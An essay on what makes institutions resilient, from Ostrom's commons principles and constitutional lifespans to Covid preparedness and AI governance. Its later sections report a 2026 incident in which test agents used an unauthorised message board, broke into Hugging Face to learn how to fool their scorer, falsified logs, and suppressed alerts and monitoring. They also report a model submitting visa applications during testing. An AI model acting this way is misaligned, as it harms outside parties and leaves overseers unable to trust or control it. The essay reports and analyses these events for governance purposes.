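In her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*, Elinor Ostrom looked for what united communities that had kept a pasture, forest or irrigation system productive for generations. Their particular rules differed, but she proposed eight broader principles that those rules seemed to satisfy.

Twenty years later, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, collected 91 studies that bore on the principles. From the detailed ones they extracted 77 cases, splitting three of the principles in two. For each case they recorded which principles the community satisfied and whether it had managed the resource successfully over the long term. The number of successes in each group follows from their counts:

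| Principle | Successes where present | Successes where absent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 | 0.69 |
| The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 31 | 4 of 11 | 0.31 |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 | 0 of 5 | 0.63 |
| Users benefit in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 | 0.82 |
| Most users can take part in changing the rules | 20 of 27 | 6 of 22 | 0.47 |
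| Somebody monitors the resource and its users | 32 of 42 | 3 of 21 | 0.59 |
| The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 | 0.79 |
| Penalties rise with the offence | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 | 0.40 |
| Users can settle conflicts cheaply and locally | 26 of 34 | 2 of 8 | 0.43 |
| The state lets users organise | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Local bodies belong to larger ones | 27 of 40 | 4 of 11 | 0.26 |

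The last column measures how closely the principle and success go together, from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect match. If *a* and *b* are the successes with and without the principle, and *c* and *d* the failures with and without it,

φ = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

(The coefficients that the paper prints for local fit and for proportional benefits do not match its counts, so the table gives the values that follow from the counts.)

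Every principle was associated with success, but some much more strongly than others. The association was among the strongest for accountable monitors. In one Nepalese forest, users paid and supervised two guards. In another, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no control over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study. Nesting local bodies in larger ones, the principle closest to polycentric governance, had the weakest association and was the only one not statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

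Some of these communities have separate rules for emergencies. The acequias, farmers' irrigation associations in New Mexico's Taos Valley, normally share water according to how much land each member owns. In a drought, they instead make sure everyone has enough to survive. Because members agree on this beforehand, they do not have to renegotiate their shares when water is scarcest.

The counts are not conclusive, partly because researchers chose which communities to write about. Most case reports also covered only some of the principles, so Cox and colleagues tested each one separately. A community that monitors its forest well may also have clear membership and fair shares, and testing them separately cannot show which of these matters. Outcomes can also influence which practices a community adopts. One study of 95 community forests in India found that forests with guards were in worse condition,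 apparently because villagers hired guards after a forest had already deteriorated.

Long-term success also does not guarantee that an institution will survive a shock. Some of the studies described communities that had managed well for a long time and then struggled with something new, such as the arrival of a timber market. Critics also argue that firm boundaries can make coping harder. Herders in the African Sahel keep overlapping zones and negotiate access as they need it, which suits land where rain falls in a different place each year.

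### Why some constitutions last

National constitutions have to withstand wars, coups and ambitious presidents. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) traced every constitution they could identify in independent states, except Britain, from 1789 to 2006. Governments had replaced 518 of the 792 constitutions and suspended 82. The average constitution lasted 17 years, and only 19% were expected to last 50. The researchers' 2009 book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the typical lifespan at 19 years.

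They then estimated how each feature of a constitution or country changed the risk of replacement in a given year, holding the others constant. A recent coup roughly doubled the risk, and defeat in war raised it by about half. Even so, more than half of constitutions survived major shocks of this kind, and the design of the document seemed to make a large difference:

- **Ease of amendment** had one of the strongest effects. The researchers estimated from each constitution's procedure how likely an amendment was in any year. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching 50, against 13% for one equally far on the difficult side.
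- **Review by courts**, which can reinterpret an old text, went with a 43% lower risk.
- **Inclusion** helped in democracies, where constitutions lasted longer if voters or an elected convention had ratified them. Referendums in dictatorships brought no such benefit.
- **Detail** helped slightly. The researchers had expected long constitutions to be brittle, but found the opposite.

*Norway's Enduring Constitution* (Ginsburg and Melton, 2014) suggests why detail might help a constitution survive. Parties who can agree on details probably trust one another, a precise text leaves less to argue about in a crisis, and specific promises give powerful groups a reason to defend it. Norway's constitution of 1814 also shows the value of amendment. Norwegians have amended it 316 times, turning a monarchy in which only property owners and officials could vote into a parliamentary democracy. Amendment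 is slow but achievable, because a proposal made in one parliament needs a two-thirds vote in a parliament elected later.

The American constitution, the oldest of all, does not fit the pattern because it is short, hard to amend and the work of a narrow group. *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the 2009 book, compares it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking.

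The amendment rule may also matter less than the 2007 figures suggest. Ginsburg and Melton returned to the question in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2014) and found that the rule predicted constitutional change less well than a country's "amendment culture", which they measured by how often the country had amended its constitutions. If so, a country that copied Norway's procedure would not necessarily amend its constitution as often as Norway does.

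Using survival as a measure has a further problem. In the theory behind the 2007 study, an easily amended constitution survives because a president who wants more power can amend it instead of abolishing it. Presidents of Brazil, Argentina and Colombia did this when they had limits on re-election lifted, so their constitutions survived but lost a limit on the president's power. Mexico's single-term limit has held since the current constitution took effect in 1917, which is better evidence that a constitution is working.

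### Preparedness, trust and Covid-19

Before 2020, several organisations had scored countries on their capacity to prevent, detect and respond to epidemics. The best-known ranking, the Global Health Security Index, put the United States first. Covid-19 then tested that capacity in nearly every country at once.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared preparedness scores with deaths per head in the major European Union countries and Britain. At first, countries with higher scores had more deaths per head (a correlation of 0.52, where 1 would be a perfect match). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the higher-scoring countries had fewer deaths (−0.55). How resilient a country looks can therefore depend on when deaths are counted.

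In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (*The Lancet*, 2022), Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues made a much larger comparison, covering 177 countries up to September 2021. They estimated how many people had caught the virus and what share of them had died. They then adjusted both figures for conditions that governments mostly cannot change quickly, such as altitude, income and population age, and compared the results with 28 things that policy might influence.

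The preparedness scores predicted neither infections nor the share of infected people who died, but higher trust predicted fewer infections. If the relationship is causal, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level everywhere would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and raising people's trust in one another to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40%. Trust did not predict the share of infected people who died, which is plausible because trust affects whether people keep their distance more than it affects how well hospitals can treat them. About 61% of the variation in infections remained unexplained.

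Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, reached a more favourable verdict by looking at excess deaths, the number above what a country would have expected without the pandemic. This avoids penalising countries for counting their dead properly. For each of 183 countries they calculated

excess deaths / deaths expected at American Covid-19 death rates for each age group.

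A ratio of 2 means that a country lost twice as many people as it would have at American rates. Before this adjustment for age, countries with higher preparedness scores had slightly more excess deaths per head, but after it they had clearly fewer (a correlation of −0.39). Scores on the index ran from 16 to 76, and with income held constant, each additional five points was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower.

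Both papers used estimates from the same institute, but they measured different outcomes and made different adjustments, so they do not flatly contradict each other. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) also found that better preparedness was associated with lower death rates after correcting for missing data and age. The result is still fragile, because it disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues used excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*. Some of the authors also work for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

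The parts of the index that predicted deaths best had little to do with epidemics:

| Part of the index | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| Infrastructure | −0.52 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency plans | −0.27 |
| Practising those plans | −0.12 |
| Number and training of epidemiologists | −0.11 |
| Running an emergency response | −0.03 |

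It seems that the index predicted deaths largely because it recorded which countries were well run.

### Resilient, or just richer?

The main difficulty with nearly all comparisons of resilience is that rich, well-governed countries have more laboratories and more trust, but would probably have coped better even without them. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 59 countries. Across the whole sample, countries with higher preparedness scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. When advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relationship weakened, and in most years it was not statistically significant in either group. Each group had fewer countries than the full sample, so the analysis could have missed a modest real effect. But most of the apparent benefit of preparedness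 was a difference between richer and poorer countries.

Trust is open to the same objection. Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study could not establish causes, and they found that people trust one another least in unequal and corrupt countries. *Social trust and COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (2024) partly avoids the problem by comparing places within one country and using surveys from 2002 to 2018, before the pandemic could have reduced trust. Places with more trust had fewer deaths, though the researchers think inequality may partly explain this.

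An experiment in Sierra Leone offers stronger evidence. About two years before the 2014 Ebola epidemic, the economists Christensen, Dube and colleagues randomly assigned some government clinics to one of two programmes, neither designed for an epidemic. In one, residents met clinic staff to discuss and monitor the service. In the other, staff competed for awards. More people began to use these clinics, and were more satisfied with them. When Ebola came, the areas around them reported more cases but had fewer deaths, apparently because sick people were more willing to come forward. Because the assignment was random, wealth and good government cannot explain the difference.

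### South Korea after MERS

A country can also be compared with itself at an earlier time. In May 2015 a traveller brought MERS, a coronavirus, to South Korea. It spread mainly inside hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. For weeks the government refused to name the hospitals, so people kept visiting them.

The reforms that followed in South Korea dealt with particular failures. A new procedure let officials approve test kits quickly in an emergency. The law required officials to tell the public where infected people had been, and allowed them to use phone and bank-card records to find out. The government also trained more outbreak investigators and raised the rank of its disease-control agency. On 27 January 2020, when the country had four confirmed cases of Covid-19, officials asked companies to develop tests, and they approved the first test eight days later. By the end of September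 2021, South Korea had reported about 2,500 deaths. The United States, with a little over six times the population, had reported about 700,000.

South Korea's fast approval of tests is a clear case of an institution correcting a known fault before the next epidemic. It is harder to say how many lives the reforms saved, because New Zealand also kept deaths very low by closing its borders, without having had a similar epidemic to learn from. South Korea was lucky that the next epidemic resembled the last one, since tests and contact tracing would have done less against a disease spread by water or insects.

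The new openness also compromised privacy, since neighbours could sometimes identify people from the published routes. When an outbreak in May 2020 began in Seoul nightclubs, some of them popular with gay men, many customers were afraid to come forward, so officials offered anonymous tests.

### The Klamath and other river basins

On many rivers and wetlands, several governments, tribes and industries share the water and have to work together. In *Adaptive governance good practice* (2018), Sharma-Wallace, Velarde and Wreford reviewed published cases of adaptive governance to find what had worked. Their list includes collaboration across levels of government, building trust, engaging communities, connecting monitoring to decisions, good leadership and using political openings. They note that it closely resembles what theorists had already recommended. The resemblance is mildly reassuring,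 but people who write up cases of adaptive governance tend to look for the practices theorists recommend, and a review of such cases cannot show how often the same practices failed elsewhere.

*The State-reinforced self-governance framework* (DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah, 2025) reports that in all six American river basins studied, including the Klamath and the Everglades, adaptation stalled where the law had not given key groups enough authority, responsibility or money to deal with their part of the problem.

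The Klamath River runs from Oregon through northern California. In the drought of 2001, the federal government cut off water to most farmers on its irrigation project to protect endangered fish. In 2002 it gave them their water, and more than 30,000 salmon died downstream. After years of hostility, farmers, tribes, fishers, conservation groups, both states and the power company PacifiCorp negotiated two agreements and signed them in 2010. One provided for removing four hydroelectric dams, and the other would have shared out the water, restored habitat and helped the farmers. Some groups did not join, including the Hoopa Valley Tribe, which thought the settlement gave away its rights.

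The negotiators had built trust and found a compromise that dozens of groups accepted. But they needed Congress, which had not taken part in the negotiations, to authorise it and pay for much of it. Some members objected to removing dams, Congress did not act, and the water agreement expired at the end of 2015. As with the five authorities, one missing approval was enough to stop the plan.

The dam agreement survived because there was another way to carry it out. In 2016 its remaining supporters rewrote it so that it needed only the federal energy regulator's approval. PacifiCorp's customers and a California bond provided the money. The regulator approved the removal in 2022, contractors finished taking out the dams in 2024, and salmon were swimming upstream of the dam sites within weeks. The water settlement had no such alternative, and in the drought of 2021 the government again cut off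 water to most of the farmers.

Removing the dams was an achievement, but it took fourteen years from the first agreement, and it is too early to know how far the salmon will recover. The lesson for anyone designing such an arrangement is to find out early whose consent it depends on, and to prepare an alternative that does not require that consent.

### When harmful institutions survive

All of this works equally well for harmful institutions. A price-fixing cartel needs clear membership, monitoring and graduated penalties for the same reasons a fishing village does. Dictators keep cash reserves abroad and several rival security forces at home, so that no one force can overthrow them. Elkins and colleagues found that the Dominican Republic had adopted 29 constitutions since 1844, more than any other country, while by their measure its government stayed consistently authoritarian. In Chile,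 the constitution that General Pinochet commissioned in 1980 outlasted his dictatorship, though with many amendments, and voters rejected proposed replacements in 2022 and 2023.

Even Ostrom's principles can support an unjust arrangement. Clear boundaries protect a pasture by excluding people who may be poorer than the members. Some critics in the review by Cox and colleagues worry that participation may be only formal while powerful local figures make the decisions. A village that excludes women from its forest committee may still manage its trees well for a century, and it would count as a success in the table.

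The exclusion of Black voters in the American South had nearly every feature of a resilient institution. A constitutional amendment prohibited states from denying the vote because of race in 1870, but by the early twentieth century southern states were excluding Black voters through poll taxes, literacy tests, primaries open only to white voters and exemptions for men whose grandfathers had voted. When the Supreme Court struck down the grandfather exemptions in 1915 and the white primaries in 1944, the other methods remained. Thousands of local registrars applied them separately, so a victory against one office changed little in other counties.

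Congress broke the system of Black disenfranchisement with the Voting Rights Act of 1965. The act suspended literacy tests in the states and counties with the worst records and required them to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, so they could no longer replace one barrier with another. In Mississippi, the share of eligible Black residents registered to vote rose from about 7% to about 60% within a few years. Many independent centres of decision had sustained the injustice, and a central authority had to overrule them to end it.

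## Fast change, irreversible errors and lock-in

After the Fifteenth Amendment was ratified in 1870, Congress took 95 years to secure the vote for Black southerners. The delay did great harm, but correction was still possible because the system of exclusion changed slowly enough for its opponents to understand it, the country survived, and Congress could overrule the officials who benefited. Adaptive governance depends on conditions like these. It fails if a problem grows faster than institutions can respond, if society cannot recover from the first serious error, or if the people responsible for an error control every means of correcting it. Much of the recent argument about such failures concerns advanced AI.

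### Response time and rate of change

A government has to notice a change, work out what it means, decide what to do and then do it. Its response time, *R*, is the sum of those four delays. If the thing it is responding to doubles every *D* months, then by the time the response takes effect it will have grown by a factor of

2^(*R*/*D*).

For AI, the best-known estimate of *D* comes from METR, the organisation that examined Anthropic's private data. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on mostly software tasks the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about threefold during a six-month response, tenfold during a year and a hundredfold during two years.

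Institutions differ enormously in how long they take. Applying METR's rate to four responses gives these figures:

| Response | Time taken | Growth in time horizon over that time |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea approved a Covid-19 test after asking companies for one | 8 days | 5% |
| OpenAI traced an intrusion to its own agents after a team saw the first signs of trouble | About 8 weeks | 40% |
| Six companies are due to have outside safety auditors after OpenAI disclosed that intrusion | Just over 5 months | Almost threefold |
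| European bodies published the first technical standard for the AI Act after the Commission's request | 41 months | About 2,700-fold |

AI was progressing more slowly in 2023, so the last figure overstates what happened while Europe waited. But it does suggest how outdated a rule could be if the next set of standards takes as long. South Korea moved quickly because of the procedure it had adopted after MERS.

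The trend may change. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the time horizon would grow about ten-thousandfold during a two-year response, compared with fourfold if it rose to a year. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) as finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own work probably accounts for most of the difference. The 3.6-month figure presumably reflects some of this acceleration already.

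Noticing is also becoming slower and more expensive. To test whether a model can do 32-hour tasks, researchers first have to find out how long those tasks take people. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of 50 such tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. Outsiders also depend on what companies let them publish. METR could state its main conclusions about Anthropic, but the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

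### What task length leaves out

A hundredfold increase in the length of tasks that AI models can complete does not mean a hundredfold increase in danger. METR's trend mainly covers work that a computer can check, which is easier to train models on. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at judging philosophical arguments. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* similarly found that the measured speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

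Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small rise in a score may correspond to a huge gain in what a model can do, or to almost none. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks might matter more for some kinds of harm than going from 50-hour to 100-hour tasks.

The danger a model poses also depends on what it can access, who uses it, and how well potential victims can defend themselves. A model that can write accounting software that would take a person a month may threaten nobody. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did much of their damage by working together, which a test of one model on one task does not measure. The time horizon is therefore better evidence of how quickly a regulator's knowledge of AI goes out of date than of how quickly the risk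 is rising.

### Closing the gap

Institutions can respond faster. Cutting the response time from two years to six months reduces growth in the meantime from a hundredfold to threefold, and most of the time saved has to come from the longest stage. Legislatures can speed up decisions by preparing powers in advance. Some delays are useful, though, because consultation and appeals protect people from hasty officials. A government can keep these protections and still act quickly if it separates stopping an activity from writing the permanent rule. For example, it might suspend a test within hours and let the suspension lapse unless someone justifies it within weeks.

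Governments can also use AI themselves. It would help most with interpretation, where people have more to read than they have time for. The independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion illustrates both the benefits and the problems. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 extremely long records of agents' work. They could cover so much only by giving much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits.

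Using several AI systems to check one another may not solve this. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, warns that agents that look independent may share the same underlying model and make the same mistakes, so their agreement may be weak evidence. The generators at Fukushima likewise failed from a common cause. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, and having them record their judgements before seeing one another's. He also proposes running matched groups of agents under different rules to find out which rules work. If AI agents resemble people closely enough, governments could test some institutional designs this way in days instead of years.

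Slowing development lengthens *D*, which gives every institution more time without requiring reform. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks, the first time it had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by only about 9% in two weeks, and the pause covered one company. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the leading companies all favoured "pacing" development, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that "it will take more than a unilateral temporary pause". He is right that a short pause by one developer gains very little time. A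 longer one needs rivals to agree, and governments take longer to reach such agreements than to do almost anything else.

### Errors that allow no second try

In a 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered dangers that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He argued that nobody can manage these by trial and error, because there would be no opportunity to learn from the error. People developed their institutions and habits of caution by living through wars, epidemics and accidents, but they have no experience of an existential disaster. They therefore have to foresee new kinds of threat and pay for prevention before any damage occurs.

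Such risks also add up when people take them repeatedly, just as a small yearly chance of nuclear war adds up over a century. Even Wildavsky, who generally preferred coping with dangers to preventing them, made an exception for errors that a society could not recover from.

Defenders of adaptation reply that people can learn from the smaller failures that usually precede a disaster. The United States and the Soviet Union learned from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, without a nuclear war, that slow messages between their leaders were dangerous. They set up a direct link the next year.

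How much protection this gives depends on how common the warnings are and what people do about them. Suppose that disasters of some kind happen at a rate of *c* a year, that warnings happen at a rate of *w*, and that each warning leads someone to fix the problem for good with probability *s*. The chance that disaster comes before the fix is

*c*/(*c* + *sw*).

If there are ten warnings for every disaster, an institution that always learns from the first warning still has a 9% chance of learning too late. The chance rises to 17% if it learns from half of the warnings, and to 50% if it learns from one in ten. If there is only one warning per disaster, an institution that learns from every warning also has a 50% chance of being too late. Bostrom's argument is therefore strongest for dangers that give little warning, and for institutions that ignore the warnings they get.

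The assumption that one fix removes the danger is optimistic. In November 1979 American military computers reported a large Soviet missile attack because someone had fed them data from an exercise. The military moved such testing to a separate site, but in June 1980 a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. People can also take a near miss as evidence of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA had found damaged seals in the booster rockets after several flights, and its managers had come to accept the damage because those shuttles had returned.

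### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them instead communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it.

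OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the incident as a "warning shot". The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. So this was a serious failure that left everyone able to learn from it, which is what the reply to Bostrom requires. The dates, from OpenAI's account and from Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, show how the learning went:

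| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for others during training |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the message board and the internet |
| 5 July | After an outage, the security team opens an incident, and the company later rebuilds the affected system |
| 8 July | Agents in the resumed tests start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face reaches its height |
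| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, contacts Hugging Face to find out whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

Staff noticed the behavior within about two weeks, then took another eight weeks to interpret it. They began stopping the tests on the day of the alert. The people handling the outage in July did not know how significant their colleagues' observations in May were, so they repaired the system without asking why the agents were behaving this way. This was single-loop learning, and the agents were communicating again within days.

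AI models had not become much more capable during those eight weeks, but the agents acted far faster than the company did once they had an opening. An institution that oversees AI agents therefore has to keep up with both their actions and the progress of the technology. Shortening a legislative process from two years to six months would not help against an attack that takes three days.

The investigation also gives a reason to expect fewer warnings in future. Some agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained some falsification, all of it small. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, but human investigators read the same records. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking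 court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). In the formula above, AI systems that can hide their failures reduce *w*, and they may do so while *c* is rising.

### What changed afterwards

Within six weeks, OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, isolated its test environments more strictly, and began to require automated monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests where its more capable models use tools. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff are now expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

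OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the intrusion. Fortune reported that the company had also judged an unreleased model, Astra, to pose a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and that its safety framework already committed it to pause development at that level. If so, a commitment written in advance worked as intended. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to revise the framework, most of which dated from 2023.

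The courts have moved more slowly. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the intrusion, and wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Any order is probably a long way off. For now, there are plenty of warnings. The state's attorney general called the intrusion one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

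Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, House members announced a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict dangerous models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Congress has not passed it. The White House obtained its voluntary accord in September. In October its AI task force told companies that they must report and remedy security incidents, but did not specify any penalties (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The immediate cause was a different incident, in which one of Anthropic's models submitted 20 visa applications through a public government form while the company was testing it. The model submitted one in May and the rest in August, and Anthropic told the State Department in October.

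This is a better record than Bostrom's argument would suggest, at least for the company. It is less clear whether OpenAI's repairs work, because Wijk and colleagues did not examine them. OpenAI also chose which dates they would cover, although they say they disclosed any case in which it withheld something important to their conclusions. They also admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. AI companies have no equivalent to the system that aviation has used to get around this problem since 1976. American pilots can report their own mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and receive some protection from penalties.

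### Values that nobody can change

An error can also be permanent when everyone survives it. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman asked whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at all the relevant tasks, could make one set of values last indefinitely. Regimes have always failed at this because rulers die, successors want different things, officials disobey, and rivals invade. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove each of these obstacles:

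1. Computers can store a detailed statement of values, or a whole AI system that understands them, in many copies, and use the copies to correct errors. The values then need not drift.
2. When a new situation arises, the institution can restart a stored system and ask how the original values apply.
3. AI systems can do the work of officials, police and soldiers, so the institution does not depend on people who might refuse, and the systems can check one another for disloyalty.
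4. If the institution has no military or economic rival, nobody outside can overthrow it.

They conclude that such an institution could probably pursue its goals for millions of years. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and they assume that developers will have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend. The claim is still very strong. National constitutions have lasted 17 years on average, which corresponds to a risk of ending of about 6% a year. An institution would have to keep that risk below about one in 1.4 million a year to have an even chance of lasting a million years.

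Much shorter periods would be bad enough, and the third step matters most for those. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They failed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, whereas AI soldiers might obey such an order.

In *Liberalism Forever*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib (2026) dispute the argument. They point out that it assumes a "dominant institution" with uncontested military and economic power, which has never existed. They think the main question is how such an institution could arise, which the technical possibility of lock-in does little to answer. Elections, separated powers and individual rights exist to stop anyone from becoming that powerful. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that most of the world's powers might agree to set the institution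 up, perhaps as a bargain that AI would enforce. Goldstein and Salib doubt that groups who disagree about values would choose such a strong and long commitment when they already have contracts, elections and legislation.

Goldstein and Salib are right that the outcome depends on institutions. But dominance can arise without an agreement. A government or company with a large enough lead in AI might take it, just as the Moscow plotters acted without their opponents' consent. A regime can also be beyond correction by its own people without dominating the world. North Korea's ruling family has held power since 1948, and nuclear weapons now protect it from invasion. Goldstein and Salib's reply holds best if elections and divided powers survive the arrival of AGI, which makes it more urgent to protect those institutions beforehand.

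### Losing influence by degrees

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route that requires neither a coup nor a hostile AI. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed people to work, buy goods, pay taxes, fight and spread ideas. As AI becomes cheaper and better at these roles, companies and governments that replace people gain an advantage over those that don't. People then lose their wages and leverage. These losses can reinforce one another, since those who gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

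This is a difficult problem for adaptive governance because each step may be small, sensible and reversible. No single decision looks like the mistake, so it is hard to choose an observation to serve as the trigger. The process also weakens whoever would correct it. In the notation used for option value, people might keep learning what was happening (*q*) while the chance that their government acted on it (*r*) fell towards zero.

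Goldstein and Salib reply that this neglects voters and taxation. If AI takes most people's jobs, most voters will want redistribution, and democratic politicians will have to provide it. People who receive a large share of the income will still be the economy's main customers, so companies will keep making what those people want.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that taxes could prevent starvation, but argue that a state living on taxes from AI profits would have little reason to represent its citizens. They compare such a state to the oil states in the Gulf. Goldstein and Salib reply that the theory of these "rentier" states concerns income from outside the domestic economy, which a government can collect with the help of very few people. If citizens owned the AI, the government would need their cooperation to tax it, and they could refuse, much as workers strike. If a single private company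 owned all of it, a majority could vote to tax, regulate or expropriate that company. Goldstein and Salib also cite Norway, which has a great deal of oil and a government that remains very responsive to voters.

Norway's history only partly supports Goldstein and Salib. It had been a democracy for decades before it found oil in 1969, whereas the Gulf monarchies had no democratic institutions when their revenues arrived. That suggests voters can control a new source of wealth if their power is secure before the wealth appears. Goldstein and Salib also allow that politics might be very different if a government owned the one dominant AI, because it could then collect the income without anyone's permission.

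Their reply works less well across borders. A country whose workers lose their jobs to foreign AI services may have few AI profits to tax, even if its voters want redistribution. A majority may also have the legal right to expropriate a company, but by then the company might be running the tax office and much of the press. Still, disempowerment is not inevitable. Goldstein and Salib point out that wages could rise if AI has so much valuable work to do that it is profitable to leave some to people. They also accept that wages could fall if AI competes with people for scarce resources such as energy. Nobody can settle this by theory, and waiting to see would be risky if the people who lose out also lose the power to object.

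### What to settle in advance

Most decisions about AI will still be correctable. A hospital can withdraw a tool that misreads scans, and thousands of other hospitals face the same choice. Prevention and planning have to cover the cases where an error is final, where the danger would arrive before a remedy is ready, or where the error would leave those who should correct it unable to do so.

Containment belongs in the first group. Developers have to isolate a model that might attack other systems before they test it, and a laboratory has to secure a dangerous virus before anyone studies it. Some experiments should not happen if nobody could contain the worst result. These precautions will sometimes be unnecessary, and the people who take them will have to accept that without ever learning which ones were.

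Slow preparations come next. The flood planners' calculation carries over to exponential growth with a small change. If a danger appears once the time horizon reaches *k* times its present length, and the safeguard takes *L* months to put in place, the decision is due in

*D* log₂ *k* − *L* months.

With *D* at 3.6 months and *k* at 10, the danger is 12 months away. A government that needs two years to train inspectors, pass a law and build secure facilities should have started a year ago. If *k* is 100, it should start now. Nobody knows *k*, and many dangers may have no such threshold, but under exponential growth at this rate, being wrong about *k* by a factor of ten changes the date by only a year. Shortening *L* is therefore usually more useful than estimating *k* precisely.

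Governments and companies also need to protect their ability to correct mistakes while they still can. For AI agents, this includes keeping records that the agents cannot alter and giving named people the authority to stop the agents. For political power, it includes deciding who may command AI systems in the army and police, which orders those systems must refuse, and how citizens will share in the income from AI. Legislators can revise the details later, but they may be unable to restore the basic protections once a government no longer depends on soldiers or taxpayers.

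Prevention can also create lock-in. An authority able to stop every dangerous experiment on Earth would need to watch everyone and overrule every government, which would bring it close to the dominant institution that Finnveden and colleagues describe. The Montreal Protocol is a more modest model. Its members gave up specific chemicals, kept control of their own governments, and can change the timetable by a vote. An agreement to limit AI would be harder to verify and its members would have to give up more, so negotiating it would probably take years, which would also count towards *L*.

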